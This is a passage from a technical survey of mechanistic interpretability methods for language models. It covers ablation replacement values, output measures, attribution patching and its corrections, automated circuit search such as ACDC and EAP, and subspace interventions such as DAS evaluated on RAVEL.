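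The gap was also large when GPT-2 small had to complete a range of years. Over 300 prompts, with logit difference as the measure, replacing the last two digits of the first year with "01" flagged five heads, and adding noise flagged eight. Only three heads were on both lists. Four of the five heads flagged by the "01" replacement also appear in earlier studies that used more elaborate methods. All these experiments used denoising, so they don't show how the two kinds of corruption compare in the other direction.

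### Optimal ablation against the other values

Li and Janson also used IOI, testing each value on one attention head or MLP block of GPT-2 small at a time. They measured the added loss, meaning how far the output moved from the model's normal output. Their version of a minimal pair was the same sentence with random names.

| Replacement | Loss under the optimal constant, as a share of the loss under this value (median component) | Rank correlation with the changed-name results |
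|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Dataset mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Same sentence, other names | 88.9% | 1 |

If we accept their definition of spoofing, about 89% of the damage from zeroing the median component came from the inserted value rather than from the lost information. The optimal constant is guaranteed to have a lower loss than zero, the mean or a random resample, so only the size of the gap is informative. The correlations aren't guaranteed, and they suggest that the optimal constant ranks components much as changing the names does, without requiring hand-designed pairs. But they come from one task, and treating changed names as the standard is a judgement.

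Optimal constants had a larger advantage when they replaced everything outside a circuit. For circuits of 1,000 edges on IOI, they gave a loss 32% lower than changed names did, 62% lower than the mean and 88% lower than random resampling. They also changed how the hand-built circuit of Wang and colleagues compared with the results of an automatic search. Under the other values, the search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less loss than the hand-built one, but with optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less.

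Li and Janson take this as a sign that the other replacement values had raised the hand-built circuit's loss through spoofing. That is plausible, because the circuit was based on a detailed understanding of the task. But the search trains the constants together with the circuit, and the constants can make up for omitted components whose output is the same on every input. A low loss under optimal constants is therefore weaker evidence that a circuit is complete.

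They also returned to factual recall in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding noise. They trained the constant on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 8.7%, compared with 12.3% under noise, so the constant removed more of the subject. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the best window under noise recovered 20.2%. Restoring windows around layers 15 to 23 recovered only 1.7% on average, against 7.0% under noise. Under noise, most layers showed small effects that a researcher could easily have mistaken for real contributions.

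Some more recent findings hold whichever replacement value researchers use. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a task in which every sum in the prompt's examples is one too high, and the model has to follow the same pattern. When the researchers ablated the heads identified for this task, the model always gave the ordinary sum, whether they used zeros, means or values specific to each prompt. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested circuits for six tasks in five models. Zeroing the heads and MLP blocks in a task's own circuit reduced accuracy about as much as zeroing those in another task's circuit. Li and Subramani report that their conclusions also held with means.

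Rankings of components are less stable. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well the effects of single ablations identify the backup heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. The score is the chance that a random backup head ranks above a random non-backup head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.603 with zero, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with Gaussian values and 0.753 with the mean. The mean worked best, but none of the four made single ablation reliable for finding backup heads.

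Zeroing heads can also make an unimportant set of heads look good. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, a 2026 study of how models adapt to low-resource languages, kept selected heads in a Llama model and zeroed all the others. For several languages, accuracy was highest when the study kept a comparison group labelled "Near-zero" rather than the proposed circuit. But removing that group did much less harm than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing the other heads may have removed some that were interfering with the answer.

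### Choosing the output measure

Even with the same patch, the list of important components depends on how the researcher measures the output. The three common measures are the probability of the right answer, the logit difference between two answers, and the KL divergence from the clean run, which compares the predictions for every token:

KL = sum over all tokens of P_clean(token) × log(P_clean(token) / P(token))

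Here P is the probability in the altered run. A helpful denoising patch reduces the KL divergence.

Measuring a patch's effect by probability can miss components that lower the right answer's logit. Two heads in GPT-2 small do this, so restoring their clean outputs in a corrupted run should make the right name less likely. But when Zhang and Nanda swapped the repeated name, the right name's probability was already down to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Their threshold for a harmful head was a drop of 0.027. Patching one of the two heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they missed it, though they detected both heads with the logit difference. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability dropped to 0.0005, and measuring probability detected neither head.

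When the repeated name was swapped, KL divergence and the logit difference identified the same seven heads. When the first two names were changed instead, the logit difference identified the three helpful heads and both harmful ones, but KL divergence identified only the helpful ones.

Heimersheim and Nanda note that a circuit with only half of the helpful components may appear to recover all of the model's performance if it also leaves out the harmful ones. KL divergence reduces this problem because it counts any departure from the original predictions as an error, whether it improves or worsens performance. But it also counts differences that may have nothing to do with the behaviour, such as changes in the probabilities of unrelated words.

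The measure can also change which position in the prompt seems to matter most. In the factual recall experiments with matched prompts, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when Zhang and Nanda measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they used the logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect only when they used the logit difference.

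Accuracy is a poor measure for exploration because it changes only when a patch moves one answer above another. If ten components each contribute a little, all the credit may go to the one that crosses the threshold, or none of them may get any. The log probability of the right answer reflects small contributions, but it hardly rises once that answer is already very likely. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. Accuracy can still be suitable for confirming a finished circuit, where the aim is to check whether the model still gets the answer right.

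## Searching all components with fast approximations

Exact patching requires one altered forward pass for every component and every pair of inputs. That is practical for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, but larger models have far more components. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons for a single 1,024-token prompt to the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, treating each token position separately. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the effects of all components for a pair of inputs from two forward passes and one backward pass.

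### Estimating an effect from a gradient

A backward pass, normally used to train a network, works back from the output and computes a gradient for every activation. The gradient is the rate at which the output measure would change if that activation changed slightly.

Let z(a) be the output measure when a component has activation a and the rest of the run starts from the base input. The component's indirect effect is z(a_source) − z(a_base). A Taylor expansion around the base activation gives:

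z(a_source) = z(a_base) + (a_source − a_base) · gradient of z at a_base + curvature terms

Dropping the curvature terms leaves the attribution-patching estimate:

estimated effect = (a_source − a_base) · gradient of z at a_base

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If a component's two entries change by 2 and −1, and their gradients are 0.5 and 0.2, the estimate is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The method needs one forward pass for the source activations, another for the base activations, and one backward pass for all the gradients. The model never runs with a changed component, so the result is a prediction of what an intervention would do.

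In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) used a fast approximation to score every edge in GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds on one GPU. Path patching would take millions of altered runs to do the same.

The method needs an output measure with a nonzero gradient at the base run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that KL divergence from the base run doesn't meet this requirement. It is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and every component gets an estimate of zero. Syed et al. use measures such as the logit difference instead.

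### Flat slopes, steep slopes and cancelling effects

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate as at the base activation. Suppose the output is tanh(a), an S-shaped curve that levels off near 1 for large a, and that a patch changes a from 4 to 0. The slope at 4 is 0.00134, so the estimated change is −4 × 0.00134, or about −0.005. The true change is tanh(0) − tanh(4), or about −1.0, so a component that controls the whole output would look irrelevant.

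The reverse patch, from 0 to 4, overestimates the effect. The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 4, while the true change is still 1.0. The approximation produces false negatives when the slope is flatter at the base activation than along the rest of the path, and false positives when it is steeper.

Syed and colleagues compared estimates with exact patching for edges in a small model that completes Python documentation. The two agreed weakly (R² = 0.27), and judging by the fitted line, the estimates were about twice the exact effects. For the outliers they examined, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, a pattern that causes overestimates.

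Integrated gradients repair both errors by averaging the slope at several points between the two activations. With five evenly spaced points, the tanh example works out as follows:

| Activation a | Slope of tanh at a |
|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.003 |
| 2.8 | 0.015 |
| 2.0 | 0.071 |
| 1.2 | 0.305 |
| 0.4 | 0.856 |
| Average | 0.250 |

Multiplying the average by −4 gives −0.999, almost exactly the true change. But doing this one component at a time takes a lot of compute, because each component needs its own series of altered runs. Zhang and Wang calculate that ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task.

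False negatives can also arise when a component has large effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 5.0 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the approximation overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 5.0 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value. Underestimating it by 10% would give 0.95, so near-cancellation can also inflate an estimate. Effects can also cancel across input pairs, which is why Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging.

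The AtP* method adds a repair for each kind of false negative. The first addresses attention weights close to 0 or 1, which hardly respond to small changes in a query or key. AtP* recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key, then multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient of the output with respect to them. Only the effect of the weights on the output is still approximated. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. On one prompt pair in the model Pythia-12B, this repair accounted for most of the improvement among attention nodes.

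The second repair, GradDrop, reduces cancellation. For each layer in turn, it sets the gradient through that layer to zero and recomputes every estimate. It then adds up the absolute values of each component's estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model in the example above has 12 layers and the head's indirect effect passes entirely through one of them. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 5.0, dropping the head's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.05, so the score is 5.5/11, or 0.5.

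The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence of the numbers in this example. If the two effects cancelled completely, the score would still be about 0.45, so GradDrop can add false positives. It also takes one extra backward pass per layer. Kramár and colleagues highlight three MLP nodes whose ranks GradDrop improved drastically. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as we would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

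### Searching for a circuit

A ranking of components is not yet a circuit. Several methods turn effects or estimates into a set of edges.

ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) relies on exact patching. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes how it represents the model as a graph and works backwards from the output. In full, the procedure is:

1. Choose a set of input pairs and a threshold.
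2. Start at the output and visit the components in reverse order, so that each one comes after everything it feeds.
3. Patch one incoming edge with its source value, leave all previously removed edges patched, and measure how much the KL divergence from the full model rises.
4. Remove the edge permanently if the rise is below the threshold. Otherwise restore it.
5. Continue back to the input. The remaining edges are the circuit.

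According to the review, ACDC rediscovered complete circuits for IOI and for comparing years. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduced ACDC, claims only that ACDC recovers most of a circuit when compared with earlier work.

Because ACDC removes edges one by one, its result depends on the order in which it tests them. When two edges do the same job, removing the first has little effect, so ACDC discards it and keeps only the second. Small increases in divergence can also add up. With a threshold of 0.01, removing 100 edges that each raise the divergence by 0.009 would raise it by 0.9, even though every removal passed the test.

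Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed and colleagues, is much simpler. It calculates the gradient estimate for every edge and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute values. It shares the errors of attribution patching, and it scores each edge separately, so it doesn't check whether the selected edges work together. But on two of three tasks, its edges agreed better with hand-built circuits than ACDC's did. This agreement can't be due to accurate estimates, because EAP's estimates match exact effects only weakly.

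*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) studies EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients to EAP. To save compute, EAP-IG moves the whole run from the base input towards the source input in steps, instead of moving one component at a time. With the paper's five steps, it takes five times as long as EAP. Two steps were too few for the year-comparison task, but any larger number gave similar, high faithfulness. The scores still didn't approximate exact patching accurately. Zhang and Wang explain that when all activations move together, each edge's score includes its interactions with the others, so it doesn't measure the edge's isolated effect.

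A fourth approach learns which edges to keep. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) introduced a version that freezes the model's weights and gives every edge a trainable mask between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the original while removing a target share of the edges. At the end of training, a threshold such as 0.5 converts each mask to "keep" or "remove". Because the masks change together, the method can find edges that matter only in combination. It needs a training run for every behaviour and more GPU memory than ordinary pruning. Because it is pushed to keep few edges, it also tends to drop one of two edges that do the same job.

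| Method | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair | Edges with flat slopes or cancelling effects |
| EAP-IG | About five times as much as EAP | Edges whose isolated effect differs from their effect when everything moves |
| AtP* | Attribution patching, up to two more forward passes, and one more backward pass per layer | Components that act through curved functions other than attention |
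| ACDC | Thousands of altered runs for each behaviour | One of two edges that do the same job, and many small contributions |
| Learned masks | A training run with many pairs, and extra memory | Edges that the sparsity target removes |

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) ran ACDC and EAP-IG on the same graph of GPT-2 small, with 20 input pairs per behaviour. Khadka measured faithfulness as 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence with every edge removed, and looked for the smallest circuit with faithfulness of at least 0.9, trying three thresholds for ACDC. The paper reports EAP-IG circuits only at round sizes, so small differences in circuit size mean little.

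| Behaviour | ACDC: edges | ACDC: forward passes | EAP-IG: edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 4,155 | 100 |
| Comparing years | 84 | 4,383 | 100 |
| IOI | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 |
| Python documentation | 502 | 19,940 | 2,000 |

EAP-IG computes its scores in only a few passes, and it lost little by doing so for the first two behaviours. For the other two, it needed four to five times as many edges as ACDC. A ranking with errors includes many unnecessary edges before it reaches the last necessary ones. ACDC also clearly failed when the model had to name a country's capital, where none of the three thresholds gave a faithfulness above 0.72.

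### Correcting for curvature

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang traced most of the error in attribution patching to the curvature of the network after the patched component. Earlier corrections focused on curvature at the component itself, such as that of a neuron's activation function. In three model families, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates for local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

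Their method restores the first term that attribution patching drops. If δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, then:

corrected estimate = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The method computes the product of H and δ directly, without building the whole matrix, by running a second backward pass through the first. In Zhang and Wang's timings, this took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching. A reliability score compares the added term with the original estimate:

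reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |original estimate|)

A small score means curvature hardly matters, while a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the tanh example, the added term is −0.021, so the corrected estimate is −0.027, still far from −1.0. The score of 4.0 correctly shows that the estimate is unreliable, though the correction can't fix it. A multi-step version divides the change into K parts and corrects each separately, and the bound on the remaining error falls as 1/K². In the example, five steps give −0.95.

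Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table shows some of their results for attention heads. Each error is an average over the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, one head at a time |
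|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | Not run |

The correction worked well for IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Pythia-410M, the change in activation was so large that one step overshot and more than doubled the error, but five steps brought the error below its original level. Zhang and Wang count ten backward passes per head for five steps, the same as for integrated gradients with ten points, and the two methods were statistically tied in most of their comparisons.

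On factual recall, neither method came close to the exact effects. Integrated gradients for a single head approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, so an error of 40.6% means either that ten points were far too few or that curvature wasn't the main cause of the error. These prompts also had a random token inserted at the fourth position, which may cause unusually large disruptions. In another test with matched prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, the one-step correction reduced the average error over all heads by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M.

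Averages over all heads can make the correction look better than it is. On 55 factual prompts in Pythia-410M, the median error per head fell from 4.1% to 1.1%, but the error for the five most important heads fell only from 68.7% to 65.6%. A researcher looking for a circuit cares most about those five heads, although the two errors have different denominators. The correction also reduced the error for neurons measured after their activation function by only 2% to 7%.

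An approximation error can remove a component from a circuit, as a case from IOI shows. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, one of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues listed, has the seventh-largest effect under exact patching. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 instead of 0.765 and ranked it 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. All of the corrected top 20 heads were in the exact top 20, up from 95% before the correction.

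Zhang and Wang recommend correcting only the components with high reliability scores. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they report 97% of the full gain with 28% of the compute. But the score already contains the correction term, so scoring every head takes the same second backward pass as correcting every head. Selecting heads by score saves compute only if the next step takes more compute than the scoring, as with a multi-step correction or exact patching.

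They also found that their correction was more accurate than AtP*. For heads in Pythia-410M, the median error was 1.0% with their correction and 2.9% with AtP*. This comparison may not be fair, because they wrote their own version of AtP*. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, which differs from the layer-by-layer procedure of Kramár and colleagues.

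### Correcting from a few exact measurements

Patching a component exactly measures its true effect, which also gives the error in its fast estimate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) uses those errors to correct the estimates for components that haven't been patched. It presents one method for a single prompt and another for many prompts on the same task.

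For a single prompt, they sort the components by estimate size, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch a small sample from each. They add the sample's median error to the estimate of every unpatched component, then use the rest of their budget to patch those with the largest estimates. If the sample's errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, every unpatched estimate rises by 0.02. Using the mean would raise them by 0.096, mostly because of the 0.40 outlier.

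They tested this on MLP neurons with 256 exact measurements per layer. The comparison method used the same amount of time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. The correction reduced the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B, and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. In Gemma-2-9B, the correction took 1.3 to 2.1 seconds per layer.

The sample has to represent ordinary components. When the median error came from the components with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled for IOI in Gemma-2-9B. The correction mainly improves the many small estimates. It did little to help find the most important neurons, since both methods already recovered almost all of the top ten in Gemma-2-9B.

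How much time the correction saves depends on the accuracy required. With a target error of 1% in Gemma-2-9B, the correction was 7.9 times as fast as patching alone for IOI. For subject-verb agreement, patching 32 neurons was enough and took 0.43 seconds per layer, compared with 1.25 seconds for the correction. For factual recall, the correction missed the target, with an error of 1.20%.

The method for many prompts corrects attribution patching's average error for each head. The researchers patch heads exactly on some calibration prompts, average each head's error, and add that average to the head's mean attribution patching estimate on new prompts. For factual recall in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% without any exact patching on the new prompts. Where the correction helped, they project that it would take 500 to 2,700 prompts to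 save as much computation as the calibration used.

The same procedure raised the error by 52% for IOI in Qwen2.5 and had no clear benefit for subject-verb agreement. The researchers had calibrated mainly on heads with large estimates, and a head's error when its estimate is large may not be typical of its error on other prompts. Using past errors to decide which heads to patch was also unreliable. With 16 measurements per prompt, and after accounting for calibration, it reduced the error by 12% for IOI in Qwen3-8B but increased it by 29% in Qwen2.5. Where it helped, it took between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts for the benefit to make up for the calibration.

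### Scanning widely, then confirming

Since exact patching is affordable for a short list, Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to choose which components to patch:

1. Estimate the effect of every component and average the absolute estimates over the input pairs.
2. Sort the components and keep those above a cut-off as candidates.
3. Patch each candidate exactly, and drop those with small effects.
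4. Patch random groups of the rejected components together to see whether the scan has missed anything large.

The third step removes false positives, so overestimates cost only compute. It can't recover a component that fell below the cut-off. A low cut-off therefore raises recall but requires more exact runs. As an invented example, suppose that 40 of a model's 1,000 components have a real effect:

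| Candidates kept | Real ones among them | Precision before confirmation | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 36 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 39 | 0.13 | 0.98 |

After exact patching, precision is 1.0 in every row, at least when components are judged by their individual effects. Recall doesn't change, because exact patching tests only the components that made the cut-off. For IOI in GPT-2 small, keeping the top 20 heads would miss head 11 in layer 4, while keeping the top 27 would include it but take seven more runs per pair.

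The second stage can also be a circuit search. Syed and colleagues ran ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept and found that the combination recovered the Python documentation circuit better than EAP alone. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) instead trains masks on the surviving edges. It warns that the cut-off has to be low enough to keep components that work together but have small estimated effects, such as the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name in IOI.

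Khadka's experiments show that the first stage can discard edges that a faithful circuit needs. He used EAP-IG to keep 3,000 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, then trained a reinforcement-learning policy to remove more. Between 30% and 50% of the edges in the final circuits had EAP-IG scores too low to be included in a circuit of the same size chosen by score alone. Deleting those edges reduced faithfulness for nine of ten behaviours. Khadka had to leave out induction because a faithful circuit for it was possible only when the first stage kept about 16,000 edges.

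The fourth step of the procedure partly protects against a cut-off that is too high. If patching many random groups of rejected components barely changes the output, large missed effects are unlikely, and Kramár and colleagues use the results to calculate a statistical bound on the size of any missed effects. The bound covers errors in the estimates, but not components with backups, which can have small effects even when their estimates are exactly right.

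## Finding the part of a state that carries a concept

A patch can show that the residual stream matters at a certain layer and position, but the activation vector there holds many concepts, and copying all of it changes them all. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Paris is in the continent of". If copying in the vector from a sentence about Tokyo changes the model's answer from "Europe" to "Asia", the vector carries the continent. But the same patch may also make the model complete "People in Paris speak" with "Japanese". To isolate the continent, a researcher has to copy only the part of the vector that carries it.

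Since neurons are often polysemantic, researchers look for a subspace, a set of directions that may each combine many neurons.

### Swapping a subspace

Tanyel and Ayvaz write the subspace interchange at a single location as:

new state = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Here h_b and h_s are the states in the base and source runs, and the columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying by Pᵀ measures how much the two states differ along each of these directions, and multiplying by P converts those differences back into a change of state. The new state matches the source along the chosen directions and the base along every direction perpendicular to them. The formula copies the whole source state if P has as many columns as the state has entries, and it patches individual neurons if each column picks out one neuron.

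Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small network that shows why the choice of directions matters. It has two hidden neurons and decides whether two inputs are both true. With true as 1 and false as 0:

neuron 1 = 0.94 × first input − 0.34 × second input

neuron 2 = 0.34 × first input + 0.94 × second input

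output = neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1.8

The network's output counts as "true" when it is above zero. Both neurons depend on both inputs, but changing only the first input always moves the state along the direction d = (0.94, 0.34).

With (false, true) as the base input and (true, false) as the source, swapping only the first input should make the network behave as it does on (true, true). The base state is (−0.34, 0.94), the source state is (0.94, 0.34), and their difference is (1.28, −0.60). The distance along d is 1.28 × 0.94 − 0.60 × 0.34 = 1.00, so the new state is (−0.34, 0.94) + 1.00 × (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). The output is 0.08, so the network correctly answers "true".

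The table compares this with two other swaps into the same base input, using two different sources. The right answer is "true" every time, because both sources have a true first input.

| What the researcher swaps | Source (true, true) | Source (true, false) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | −0.26, false | 0.08, true |
| The whole state | 0.08, true | −0.52, false |
| The direction d | 0.08, true | 0.08, true |

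Neuron 1 transfers only part of the first input's effect, along with part of the second's. The whole state transfers both effects in full. Only d gives the right answer for both sources.

### Ways to choose the directions

In this network, we can read d off the weights. In a language model, researchers have to estimate it from data, and their methods differ mostly in what they optimise.

| Method | Training signal | Data needed | Can it find an unforeseen concept? |
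|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | None beyond averaging each class | Labelled inputs | No |
| Linear probe | Predicting the label from the state | Labelled inputs | No |
| Principal components | Capturing as much variation as possible | Unlabelled inputs | Only if it causes much of the variation |
| Learned neuron mask | The right output after a swap | Input pairs with counterfactual answers | No |
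| Distributed alignment search | The right output after a swap | The same, usually from a hypothesised causal graph | No |
| Dictionary features | Rebuilding the state from few features | Many unlabelled inputs | Yes, if the dictionary has a feature for it |

The difference of means is the simplest method. The researcher averages the states for, for example, sentences with singular subjects, does the same for plural subjects, and subtracts one average from the other. In the small network, this gives exactly d if all four combinations of inputs are equally common. But if the two inputs are always equal in the data, it gives (0.60, 1.28), which mixes them. The labels therefore have to vary independently of any other concepts the researcher wants to keep separate.

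A linear probe uses the weights of a trained classifier as its direction, and that direction may capture information that the model doesn't use. The difference of means has the same weakness, since neither method uses the model's output.

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the states vary most. It needs no labels, but someone still has to work out what each direction represents, and the largest variation may be unrelated to the concept. In the small network with equally common inputs, the states vary equally in every direction, so the method does not single out d.

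A learned neuron mask keeps the original neurons and trains a weight between 0 and 1 for each. The patched neuron is a mixture:

new value = (1 − weight) × base value + weight × source value

Training rewards the counterfactual answer and penalises large masks, while a temperature setting gradually pushes the mask weights to 0 or 1. Huang and colleagues call this differential binary masking. The method can only select whole neurons, so it couldn't isolate the first input in the small network.

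Distributed alignment search (DAS) removes that restriction by learning the directions themselves. Like the mask, it learns from the effects of interventions. A researcher must specify what the model should output after each swap, so DAS can test only concepts that someone has already thought of.

Dictionary features come from a sparse autoencoder, which Huang and colleagues trained on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity. It turned each state of 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features, and its training penalized both errors in rebuilding the state and the use of many features. As with principal components, researchers have to interpret the features afterwards. Huang and colleagues used labels only after the autoencoder had learned its dictionary, when they trained a classifier to choose the features for each concept.

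### Training DAS

DAS starts from a hypothesised causal graph, a simple algorithm that may describe how the model solves the task. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model adds two-digit numbers with a carry variable, which is 1 if the last digits add up to 10 or more. To find a subspace for it, a researcher would:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of directions, and start with random perpendicular directions for P.
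2. Draw a base and a source input, such as 17 + 75 and 23 + 41.
3. Work out the counterfactual answer with the hypothesised algorithm. The base sum has a carry and the source sum has none. Removing the carry from 17 + 75 gives 82, so 82 becomes the training label.
4. Run the model on the source and save its state, then run it on the base with the subspace interchange in place.
5. Compare the model's output with 82 and use gradient descent to adjust P so that 82 becomes more likely. Keep the columns perpendicular and the model's own weights frozen.
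6. Repeat for many pairs, then measure how often the patched model gives the counterfactual answer on new pairs.

The share in the last step is called interchange intervention accuracy. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the counterfactual answer as the behaviour that would have followed if only one variable had changed. In this example it differs from both the base answer, 92, and the source answer, 64, so copying the source's answer would not count as success. For subject-verb agreement, the graph needs only one variable, whether the subject is singular or plural. The counterfactual answer is then the source's verb, and minimal pairs supply all the labels.

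Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that had learned to classify two pairs of objects as alike when both pairs match or neither does. They hypothesised that the network first computes whether each pair matches. In the first layer, DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00 with 16 neurons, while searching through groups of neurons reached at most 0.60. When they hypothesised instead that the layer stores the first object's identity, DAS stayed at about 0.5, which is chance, so at least in this test it did not confirm every hypothesis they tried.

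Their second experiment shows that a description of a subspace can be misleading even when it gets a perfect score. They looked in BERT for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". DAS found a subspace in layer 9 with an accuracy of 1.00. They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and split it into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98. The subspace controlled the answer as predicted, but it stored the identities of the two words rather than whether one entailed the other. In the first network, a similar attempt to split the variable failed.

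DAS has several variants, each of which changes one part of the procedure:

- Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size of the subspace. It trains soft masks over the rotated directions and gradually turns them into yes-or-no choices, so researchers don't have to try one size after another.
- Huang and colleagues learn only the directions they intend to swap. A full rotation for a state of 4,096 numbers has about 16.8 million entries, but 164 directions (4% of the total) have about 672,000.
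- Multi-task DAS, from the same paper, adds a second training signal that penalises changes to other concepts.
- CDAS, which Tanyel and Ayvaz describe, trains the patched model to match the source run's whole next-token distribution instead of maximising one answer's probability.

### Testing whether other attributes stay the same

Ordinary DAS gets no reward for leaving other concepts alone, so its subspace may include them. *RAVEL* tests for this with cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of the 3,552 cities, for example, has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. After swapping a subspace for one attribute, Huang and colleagues ask the model about that attribute and the others:

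Cause = share of tests in which the target attribute takes the source's value

Iso = share of tests in which another attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Cause and Iso resemble Canby and colleagues' completeness and selectivity, but are computed from the model's own answers instead of a validation probe. Both were measured on Llama2-7B at the last token of each entity, using the layer with the best score. One set of tests used entities absent from training, and the other used new prompts.

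| Method | Disentangle, new entities | Disentangle, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Neuron mask | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Multi-task neuron mask | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

(The adversarial probe looks for the subspace whose removal would most confuse a classifier, an idea from concept erasure.)

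An intervention that changes nothing has an Iso of about 100% and a Cause of about 0%, so its Disentangle score is about 50%. The sparse autoencoder scored slightly below that. A harmonic mean, like the one Canby and colleagues use, would have given the do-nothing intervention a score near zero. The ranking is still useful, but a score of 57% is only about 7 points above that of changing nothing.

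Choosing the size of the subspace involves the same trade-off between precision and coverage as choosing components. Huang and colleagues varied the size from about 1% to 50% of the dimensions, and larger subspaces generally had higher Cause scores but lower Iso scores. Multi-task DAS, which adds the second training signal, improved the balance. With ordinary DAS, intervening on the subspace for a city's continent also changed the time zone the model gave in 62% of tests. Multi-task DAS kept such side effects small for most pairs of attributes.

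Some pairs stayed entangled even then, especially country with language and latitude with longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, possibly because of how the model stores them. If the model doesn't keep two attributes apart, no method can score 100% on both measures. Results also varied by layer. For a city's country, multi-task DAS had a fairly high Cause score from layer 8 onwards, but its Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the combined score peaked. Choosing the first layer with a strong effect would have given a much less precise site.

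### Comparing methods on grammar

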